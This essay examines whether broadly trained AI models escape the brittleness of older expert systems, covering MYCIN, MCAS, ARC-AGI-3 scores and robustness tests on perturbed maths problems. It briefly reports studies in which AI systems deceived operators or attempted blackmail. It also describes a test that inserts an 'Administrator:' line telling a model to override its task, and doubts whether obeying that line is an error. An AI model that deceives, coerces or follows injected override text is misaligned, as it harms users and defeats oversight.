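# Does General-Purpose AI Escape the Brittleness of Narrow Automation?

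## What "brittle" means in automation

Brittleness is the tendency of an automated system to perform well in the conditions its designers foresaw and to fail, sometimes badly, outside them. The metaphor comes from materials such as glass, which snaps where copper would bend. Artificial intelligence researchers were using the word by the early 1980s, mainly about rule-based automation, which is software whose programmers write out its behaviour in advance as explicit rules or control laws. Examples are a program that approves loans from a checklist and an autopilot that holds an altitude. Each has a competence envelope, the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably, and arguments about brittleness are mostly about the edge of that envelope.

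General-purpose AI, by contrast, is a model trained on very broad data that people can ask to do tasks nobody designed it for. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. Many people expect these systems to escape brittleness, or at least to fail more gently, because a model with no rule for a situation may still have general knowledge that applies. That expectation is hard to assess because "brittle" has meant several things, and a system can be brittle in one sense but not another.

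### A car with measles

An old illustration comes from the literature of Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense into a computer, largely by hand. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) credits the story to Lenat and his co-worker R. V. Guha. A user consults an expert system, a program intended to embody a specialist's knowledge of one domain, in this case skin diseases. The user describes a 1969 Chevrolet as the patient. The program asks whether there are spots on the body, and the user answers yes. It asks what colour they are, and the user answers reddish-brown. It asks whether the trunk has more spots than other places, and the user answers no. The program then reports that the patient has measles.

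Panton and colleagues don't name a program, so the story is better read as an illustration than as a test result, but the mechanism is real. A rule of this kind checks whether the answers match a pattern, and "body" and "trunk" fit cars as well as people. No rule covered what sort of thing can be a patient, because nobody building a dermatology program would think to write one. A human doctor relies here on knowledge so ordinary that it goes unstated, such as the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases, which is one of Panton and colleagues' examples.

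They pair the Chevrolet with a second case that is probably more instructive. A program authorises a car loan for an applicant who has entered his age as 18 and his time in the same job as 20 years. A clerk would suspect a mistake (perhaps he meant two years, or 20 months), but the program treats long employment as a sign of a good risk. Nobody would enter a car into a medical program by accident, but people mistype forms every day. Panton and colleagues add the example of a transcriptionist who swaps a patient's weight and age, which could lead to a dangerous dose. A program can therefore fail inside its intended domain as well as outside it, whenever an input breaks an assumption that no one wrote down.

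### Two definitions and three senses

In *CYC*, an early account of the Cyc project, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) base their case on a 1983 passage by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy granted that expert systems often performed very impressively in their specialities, but he called them brittle, meaning that they were difficult to expand beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that they "usually do not recognize their own limitations". He attributed both problems to a lack of common sense.

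*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), first given as a lecture, illustrates this definition with MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. MYCIN is a collection of rules, each with a pattern part and an action part. The program tests a rule's pattern against its database of facts about the case, carries out the action if the pattern matches, and otherwise moves to another rule. This process produces both its questions to the physician and its final recommendation of antibiotics. McCarthy reports that, within its domain, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

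MYCIN represented little of the world around an infection. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy describes two ways of reaching the resulting limits, only one of which was visible to the user. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was completed, and when a user entered that unfamiliar kind of bacterium, the program replied "unrecognized response". If the user instead reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, in output that looked like any other advice. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that, because the immediate danger in cholera is diarrhoea and MYCIN had no rule about it.

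Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted the same gap in programs like MYCIN generally. These programs focus narrowly on a single task, and their explicit knowledge often includes no statement of its limits.

The other definition comes from David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations and machines cope with surprise. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he defines brittleness as "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system beyond its boundaries for handling disturbance and variation. He assumes that every system has such boundaries, because its resources are finite and its environment changes. He asks how the system behaves as it crosses them.

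The two definitions of brittleness overlap only partly. McCarthy's doesn't cover how steeply performance falls, and Woods's doesn't cover how many tasks a system can do. Under Woods's definition, a system that can do a great many tasks would still be brittle if it collapsed at its limits. Together, the two texts raise three separate complaints, which are easier to discuss if each has its own name.

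Narrow scope is McCarthy's point that the envelope covers few tasks and takes a great deal of work to enlarge. Abrupt boundary is Woods's point that performance collapses at the edge of the envelope instead of declining gradually. Hidden boundary extends McCarthy's remark about limitations to include the user. He was writing about programs, and a limit that a program fails to detect may still be obvious to the person using it. The physician reading MYCIN's advice on cholera would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea too. A boundary is fully hidden when neither the system nor the user can detect that it has been crossed. On the human side, Woods writes that people's estimates of where a system's boundaries lie easily become misplaced and overconfident, and that systems are in general more brittle than those responsible for them realise.

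Four familiar systems show how the senses come apart.

| System | Narrow scope | Abrupt boundary | Hidden boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes: arithmetic only | Yes: right answers, then none | No: the display shows an error |
| Skin-disease expert system | Yes: one branch of medicine | Yes: a sound diagnosis, then measles in a car | Yes, unless the user knows better |
| MCAS, flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX | Yes: one adjustment to one control surface | Yes: a correction turns into a dive | Yes, for the software and at first for the pilots |
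| Chatbot | No | Disputed | Often: a false answer can read like a true one |

A calculator is very narrow software, but this rarely bothers anyone because its failures are visible. When a number grows too large, it stops, and the user turns to another tool. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy (1984) made a related point in the discussion after his lecture, that purely computational programs don't need common sense. He said the physician was supposed to supply it when using MYCIN, and he thought it unclear whether the program itself needed any. Chatbots are roughly the opposite of calculators. They will attempt almost anything, and when they cause trouble, it is because their good answers are hard to tell from their bad ones.

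The table has no example of a narrow system whose performance declines gradually outside normal conditions, but a central heating boiler, which does a single job, is one. In an exceptionally cold week, it runs without pause and the house settles at 16 degrees when the thermostat is set to 20. Everyone indoors notices, but the heating doesn't fail.

### The literal-minded machine

The skin-disease program and MYCIN both followed their rules faithfully. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described that kind of failure before expert systems existed. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he discussed a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a dried monkey's paw grants wishes. A couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation from their son's employer, because the son has died in an accident at the factory. Wiener called magic "singularly literal-minded" because it grants what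 people ask for, which may be neither what they intend nor what they should have asked for. He expected automation to behave in the same way. A machine playing a war game for victory will pursue victory even if that exterminates its own side, unless the programmer has written survival into the definition of winning.

Wiener touches on two faults. The first is in the goal, when the person giving the instruction leaves out a condition that any human listener would have assumed. The second is in the picture of the world behind the instruction, which can lead a machine to do exactly the right thing for a situation other than the one it is in. Wiener observes that the rules of war games have never caught up with the facts of real war, so a machine trained on the game would be prepared for the previous conflict.

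MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, had the second fault. Boeing gave the 737 MAX airliner larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At steep angles to the oncoming air, the engines tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor falsely indicated a steep angle. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

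Lowering the nose is the right response when an aircraft is close to stalling. These aircraft were not, and the software had no way to detect this. Each had two sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings. The pilots would have had difficulty noticing the error because Boeing had not explained MCAS in their manual before the first accident.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive when they disagree. The added check lets the software detect one boundary that was previously hidden, but the software is no broader than before and has no more common sense. Someone who treats the senses of "brittle" as a single property, caused by a lack of one thing, would have no reason to expect this fix to help.

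This fix is limited, however. In 1964, Wiener thought "failsafe" devices legitimate and useful against a particular danger that engineers understand, but of very little value against one whose nature they have not yet recognised. Comparing two sensors guards against one bad sensor but not against the next assumption that fails, because designers cannot write a check for a condition that has not occurred to them. The hope for general-purpose AI is that a model with broad knowledge might detect that something is wrong in a situation nobody anticipated.

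Wiener thought that machines that learn were likely to be literal-minded too. But he had in mind game-playing machines, which were given only the rules and a definition of winning. A language model trains on a vast amount of human writing, much of which shows what people usually mean by what they ask. So his argument does not carry over directly, at least for the fault in the goal. It is less clear that broad training helps with the other fault, where the system understands the request but has wrong information about the present situation.

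### Degrading gracefully and extending gracefully

The usual hope for general-purpose AI is that it will degrade gracefully, losing performance gradually and within bounds as conditions worsen, as the boiler did in the cold week. The boiler also illustrates what Woods calls saturation, the point at which a system has used up its capacity to respond to further demands. Once the boiler is running at full power, it cannot produce more heat on an even colder night.

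Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to stretch and find new ways of working when surprise challenges its boundaries. Woods (2015) introduced the term while sorting out the many uses of the word "resilience", to distinguish this ability from robustness and from the ability to rebound after a shock. According to a short wiki summary of his scheme, *The Four Concepts Of Resilience*, robustness and graceful degradation only mitigate a breakdown, whereas a system with graceful extensibility can grow from the surprise.

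A hospital emergency department, one of Woods's standard examples, illustrates the difference. Suppose a train crash sends in four times the normal number of patients. If the staff carry on as before, only more slowly, everyone waits longer and care gets somewhat worse. This is degradation, though it may be graceful. If they postpone routine cases, borrow nurses from other wards and treat people in the corridor, they have changed how the department works. In Woods's terms, they have extended performance past the old boundary by drawing on new resources, relationships and priorities.

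People who say that an AI system "handles the unexpected" could mean either of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A language model that correctly answers nine in ten ordinary questions and eight in ten strange ones has degraded gracefully, but it has not extended its capabilities.

Extension, unlike degradation, also requires a system to recognise when its current plan is still adequate and when it no longer fits. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) treats this ability as basic. A system with a hidden boundary lacks it when it matters, so the system cannot extend itself past that boundary, though it can still degrade without anyone noticing. An abrupt boundary is dangerous partly because it is sudden, but making it gradual does not make it visible. In one respect a gradual decline is worse, because a collapse usually attracts attention, while a slow loss of accuracy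 may go on for months.

Panton and colleagues held that expert systems were brittle mainly because they lacked common sense, and Lenat's remedy was to build a very large store of general knowledge by hand. Broad training supplies much of the same knowledge. A current chatbot told that its measles patient was a 1969 Chevrolet would very likely reply that the spots are rust. This is good evidence about the model's scope, but weaker evidence about how its performance falls off as a task moves away from its training data, and weaker still about whether the model or its user can tell when that has happened. Narrow scope, abrupt boundaries and hidden boundaries occurred together in the old expert systems, so it was natural to expect one cure for all three. It is an open question which of them broad training removes.

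## Narrow scope and the argument from breadth

The argument that broad knowledge protects against surprise is older than language models and began as an observation about people. Lenat and colleagues argued that when people face an unexpected situation and their expert knowledge doesn't apply, they draw on more and more general knowledge, though reluctantly, because it is less powerful. A mechanic facing an unfamiliar engine still knows roughly how engines work, and a driver who knows nothing about engines still knows to pull over when there is smoke. A machine that knew enough about the world could presumably do the same and always have some knowledge to draw on.

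### Falling back on general knowledge

Lenat and colleagues counted three things as general knowledge: the facts in an encyclopedia, the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers have (such as that an object can't be in two places at once), and everything a person knows about unrelated subjects. People use their knowledge of unrelated subjects by analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of treatment as a war and borrow the idea of containing an enemy that cannot yet be defeated.

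Their worked example shows how this would help a rule-based program. Suppose an expert system contains the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule looks complete to a human reader, who already knows what patients and interviews are. The program has only labels for these things, so it has no basis for rejecting a yes. Its builders normally discover exceptions one at a time, from wrong diagnoses, and add each by hand. They might add "unless the patient might lie about X" and a list of things people lie about, which someone must then update as social attitudes change.

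Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to work out the exceptions itself. Once told that a medical interview is a kind of questioning, it could look up general facts about communication and memory. The listener must understand the question, the speaker must want to give a true answer, and both must remember accurately. Negating each fact gives a way for the rule to fail: the patient misunderstood, lied, or misremembered. Nobody has to foresee these failures for medicine specifically.

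They wrote that an online encyclopedia would be of little use because the AI of the day could extract practically nothing from raw text. They planned instead to translate about 400 varied encyclopedia articles into a structured form by hand, and then have 10 to 50 people add roughly 30,000 more by copying and editing the existing entries.

John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, proposed learning instead. In his 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness*, the programmer supplies a general-purpose learning procedure and the system finds its own rules. Many simple rules run in parallel and compete to act. Rules that contribute to a success gain strength, and a genetic algorithm recombines strong rules to make new ones. A broad rule can cover a situation until experience produces a more specialised one.

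Today's language models take little from the technical methods of either project, but they combine Lenat's goal of a very large store of general knowledge with Holland's preference for learning it. Developers train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal settings when the prediction is off. Ordinary facts help with prediction, so the model picks up a great many of them, including the kind Lenat expected people to type in.

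The model can also go beyond its training by learning from the prompt and using tools. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game, the model will often give sensible advice about how to play it, without further training. With tools, it can look up a manual published last week or write and run a short program.

### Four steps and their weak points

The modern argument from breadth usually appears as a general impression and not as a proof. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

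1. Rule-based automation fails when a case arises that no rule fits.
2. A broadly trained model always has something relevant to go on.
3. Knowledge that is less specific to the case still gives a usable answer.
4. Therefore the model's performance declines gradually as cases become less familiar.

The description of rule-based automation is only half right, because such systems fail both when no rule covers a case and when a rule applies where it shouldn't. MYCIN's reply to an unfamiliar bacterium was a visible failure but not a dangerous one. The cholera advice and the measles diagnosis were worse, and in both cases a rule fitted a situation its author had not pictured. A broad model could make this second kind of mistake too.

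It is also doubtful that a broad model always has relevant information to draw on, though it can always produce an answer. Its basic operation is to compute a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, and it can do this as readily for a question about a drug that doesn't exist as for one about aspirin. Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, with mixed success, whereas a simple rule-based program does nothing by default when no pattern matches.

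A model can also be trained on broad data that contains nothing close to the case at hand. A million extra documents on other subjects make a model broader without bringing its training data any closer to a disease that nobody has described. They do raise the chance that something in the data resembles a typical request, which is probably why broad models handle ordinary requests so well. But the cases at issue here are atypical ones that nobody expected.

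Less specific knowledge gives a usable answer in some cases but not in others. A doctor who could not identify cholera but knew that severe diarrhoea kills by dehydration would give fluids, which is the right treatment. But a doctor who knew only that a patient with Legionnaires' disease had pneumonia might well prescribe a penicillin-type drug, which doesn't work against the bacterium responsible, as it lives inside the patient's own cells. Lenat and colleagues noticed a similar problem with analogies. Some fail gently at their limits, but others, such as treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones, can be a powerful guide in one situation and "a fatal trap" in a nearly identical one.

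Approximate knowledge is useless for some tasks. Around 1970, at MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a rule-based program that obeyed typed English commands to move blocks around a simulated table. It kept an explicit record of where every object was, so long conversations were no harder for it than short ones. Zhao and Macbeth (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 transcripts of SHRDLU conversations and asked simple questions about where the objects had ended up. GPT-4 did well on basic tasks but struggled with complex spatial relationships and with keeping track of objects, and its accuracy fell to 16% in some conditions with longer dialogues. Zhao and Macbeth concluded that GPT-4 appeared to be no match for SHRDLU, one of the earliest programs of its kind.

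GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is poor evidence about current models, but it still shows that a model with broad knowledge can be unreliable. GPT-4 had surely read a great deal about blocks, tables and boxes, but knowing how such things generally behave isn't enough to work out which block is under the pyramid after twenty moves. SHRDLU, which could discuss only its blocks world, could answer that question.

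Finally, even if broad knowledge usually helps, it makes decline gradual only on average. Suppose a model gets ten familiar cases right, then gets eight of ten unfamiliar ones right and two disastrously wrong. Its average score has fallen by a fifth, which looks gradual, but it failed completely for the two people whose cases it got wrong.

### Games without instructions

These objections concern what might happen when a model is given something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up, built the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test this. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both what the controls do and what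 counts as winning.

The designers tried to make prior experience useless. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding that objects persist and collide, things can be inside other things, gravity pulls, and some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too alike. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones.

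This is close to a direct test of Lenat's idea, because it removes specialist knowledge and leaves only the most general kind to fall back on.

People manage the games reasonably well. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level the first time they played. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody has solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

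The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a run at about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score around 4%.

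The best model tested at the March 2026 release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% according to the foundation's revised April figures. A model with a score that low can have completed little beyond the easy opening levels. All the models tested had been trained on far more text than any human player has read.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation explained the failure in terms much like the distinction between breadth and closeness. It argued that current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can automate a field if the underlying model already knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It said human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

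An experiment with harnesses supported this view. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on all the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another it scored 0.0% either way. Some of the competence evidently came from the strategy that people had built into the harness, and it did not extend beyond what that strategy covered, as in an expert system.

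### What changed by September

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model on 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's model with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both tests used the same semi-private games.

The two figures differ mainly because of memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when a conversation grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

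OpenAI had identified the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and adding compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

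OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra point the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the most telling comparison. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if the two models had taken the same test. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

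The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models fairly. The Provider Adapter is probably more useful for predicting how an agent will behave in use, because products normally keep this kind of memory. Changing how much the same model remembers moved the score by 37 points, so the competence envelope belongs to the model and its harness together.

Later models have done as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026. For November, it lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Scores this high are most likely Provider Adapter results.

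So language models can now cope with some unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra's behaviour also looks like what Lenat hoped for. With its reasoning retained, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it is facing. Winograd built much the same bookkeeping into SHRDLU, and GPT-4 did it badly. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added a module for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols as new dangers appeared.

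Three things limit how much this supports the argument from breadth. The first is that broad training isn't sufficient. In the same November table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a few example grids, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% and 5.81%. These are general-purpose models as well, so Astra's success in the games required something more than broad training.

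It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still were by September. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many puzzles like those in the earlier ARC benchmarks that the models had little adapting left to do. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way by generating thousands of lookalike games. The private games are harder to cover because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much came from adaptation and how much from preparation. If most of the score came from preparation, Astra's envelope has grown, which matters a good deal in practice, but the result is little evidence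 of how Astra performs outside that envelope.

The other limit is that performance on unfamiliar tasks does not always decline gradually. ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern" when it tested models on new games. A leading model makes no progress until it has grasped how a game works, after which it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models that solved a new game to need far more exploration than people. Averaging results over many games can make this pattern look like a gradual decline.

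ARC-AGI-3 also tests a forgiving kind of novelty. As ARC Prize points out, its games are tightly bounded and deterministic, with fixed goals. A player can try an action, see exactly what it does and often undo it. Someone choosing a drug dose for an unfamiliar illness can't do that. The results are good evidence that a broad model can learn a new situation by experimenting in it, but much weaker evidence about situations where the first attempt has to be right.

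### The case for staying narrow

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, holds that narrow scope, which the argument so far treats as a defect, can be a safeguard. In a New York Times passage that Goforth reproduces in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Marcus argues that the industry has been unable to guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and cites studies in which such systems deceived their operators or attempted blackmail. He writes that more specialised systems won't misbehave in that way because their operating parameters are much narrower. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software.

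This argument clearly has some merit. AlphaFold outputs protein structures, so it cannot produce blackmail. Its users can check it against a single kind of task, whereas nobody can list everything people will ask of a chatbot. It is also fairly obvious when someone tries to use a specialised tool, such as a calculator, for the wrong job.

But the argument covers only certain kinds of failure. MCAS was about as narrow as software gets, and it still brought down two aircraft. Its narrow parameters ruled out blackmail but did not stop it from doing its one task at the wrong moment. Waymo is also an awkward example, because driving is a single task but a public road can put almost anything in front of a car. A driving system therefore needs some way to handle things its designers did not list.

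Marcus and the defenders of breadth may also be talking about different things. His concern is what a system is able to do, while Lenat's was what a system knows, and a designer can choose these separately. In the earlier example of the 18-year-old who claims to have spent 20 years in his job, a language model with wide general knowledge would very probably notice the contradiction. The lender could allow the model only to pass the form to a clerk, not to approve the loan. This arrangement still depends on the model noticing that something is wrong, and on the clerk having the time and knowledge to deal with it.

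## Small input changes and abrupt boundaries

Ordinary questions rarely expose an abrupt boundary, because the people who write them tend to stay well inside it. Researchers have therefore made small changes to questions that a model answers correctly. The mildest change is a perturbation, such as a paraphrase or a typing error, which leaves the correct answer the same. If the model then fails, the original question was close to the edge of the model's competence envelope, even though it seemed well inside.

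Some well-known tests go beyond rewording a familiar task and change one of its conventions, so the answer changes but the method doesn't. Researchers call these counterfactual versions of the task. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of 14 + 57, which is 71 in ordinary arithmetic but 73 in base 8, where a column carries at eight instead of ten. A person who understands carrying can work this out, if slowly, but a model that has mostly learned base-10 sums may answer 71.

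### Shuffled alphabets and grade-school sums

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, cites a 2024 study of counterfactual tasks by Wu and colleagues as evidence that models often recite procedures instead of reasoning robustly. Small models can lose much of their accuracy when questions come with invented rules that contradict what the models have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that such rules reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 41.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and from 64.2% to 36.0% in one with 3 billion.

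Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models analogy puzzles, such as "If ABC changes to ABD, what should IJK change to?" Both answered IJL. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People could still solve most of these puzzles, but they were much harder for the models, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where Mitchell is a professor. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) says the study compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 136 people. Lewis and Mitchell also used a puzzle made of a grid of numbers with one cell blank. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that moving the blank away from the bottom right corner made little difference to people, but the models did worse.

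These results show that performance fell, but not how steeply. A follow-up, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), tested Meta's Llama-3.1 70B on letter puzzles with alphabets shuffled to different degrees. The model's accuracy fell further the more the alphabet departed from the normal one. This is a real weakness, since the task is logically the same throughout, but the decline looks gradual rather than abrupt.

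GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, was the test that drew the most attention. They turned 100 grade-school word problems from the public benchmark GSM8K into templates, then made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. If the original had Ana baking 12 loaves and selling 7, a version might have Tom baking 31 and selling 18. Accuracy fell on the new versions across 25 models, and they suggested that the models were limited in logical reasoning. They also added clauses that seemed relevant but weren't, which in Ana's problem might be that four of the loaves had seeds. Golsefid reports that adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

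The finding about names and numbers has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the 25 models. The 5,000 questions are 50 versions each of 100 problems, and versions of the same problem are similar in difficulty, so they amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. The baseline has only 100 questions. When the analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between problems, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of those eight models.

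This doesn't show that the models are robust, because with 100 baseline questions a drop of several points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also didn't test the irrelevant clauses, and they tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. Their more lasting result is probably that the models failed for different reasons. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problem but not multiply reliably. Meta's Llama 3 8B got much worse, and often returned no answer, when the examples in its prompt showed the working in a different format. Only two models seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training data.

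### How later models do

Golsefid returned to the same 100 problems in August 2026 with a more finely graded test. A language model generated variants in seven families, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant sentences, at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the variants, for instance because the meaning had changed, leaving 4,473. The table gives the percentage scores of three of the four models Golsefid tested. In every row except the first, the scores give more weight to variants that changed more of the text.

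| Change to the problem | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 94.3 | 98.0 |
| Paraphrase | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.5 |
| Typing errors and noise | 85.3 | 93.5 | 98.9 |
| Different layout | 81.2 | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 68.3 | 94.7 | 96.6 |
| Extra background text | 64.8 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| Conflicting instructions | 69.2 | 74.0 | 87.1 |
| Question made unanswerable | 70.9 | 66.2 | 69.5 |

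GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025. Irrelevant sentences, which had greatly reduced scores in the GSM-Symbolic tests, lowered the older model's score by about 21 points but barely affected the newer ones. The problems are easy and have been public for years, so the newer models may have partly memorized them, and Golsefid tested no 2026 model. Even so, the 2024 results are a poor guide to how current models handle this kind of distraction.

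The last two rows need more care. At the highest level, a conflicting instruction might begin with "Administrator:" and tell the model to override its task. Golsefid counts obeying it as an error, but it isn't clear that a model should ignore an administrator. The unanswerable questions are a clearer failure. When a problem left out essential information, models noticed 92% to 95% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three models in the table flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer anyway. The prompt's request for a final number may have encouraged this, but the prompt made the same request when information was missing.

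In Golsefid's overall results, accuracy holds up fairly well through four levels and then drops sharply at the fifth, where o4-mini scores 65%. The drop is not clear evidence of an abrupt boundary, because the impossible premises are all at level five, and they are a different kind of problem rather than a more severe version of the same one. Within the paraphrase family, no model fell below 80% of its own baseline at any level.

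Performance can fall steeply when a change makes the task harder. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on Raven's matrices, the IQ-test puzzles in which one picture in a pattern is missing. The model scored 86.6% on the standard set. On a version with longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures showed, it scored 17.0%, close to guessing, although it used 3.4 times as much reasoning text. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell whether performance dropped suddenly or declined gradually between the two points.

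People also make mistakes on altered puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared language models with 100 people on genuine riddles and on altered ones with a plain, literal answer. People got only 65.8% right overall, but they adapted their approach to the puzzle, using inventive reasoning on 63.3% of the genuine riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones. The models adapted significantly less, and they typically erred by giving an inventive answer to a question that no longer needed one.

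### Faults, new formats and paraphrases in agents

A wrong answer to a sum is easy to see and usually harmless, so we can learn little from these tests about agents that book flights or issue refunds. The most thorough study of agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering the idea that reliability is separate from average success. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures 12 quantities across the four.

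The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Its short final answers are graded against the correct ones, and people typically get more than 90% right. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policies and changes a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up correct. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept the remaining 26.

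The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, though the hardware and the way servers group requests still cause small variations. They then disturbed the tasks in three ways.

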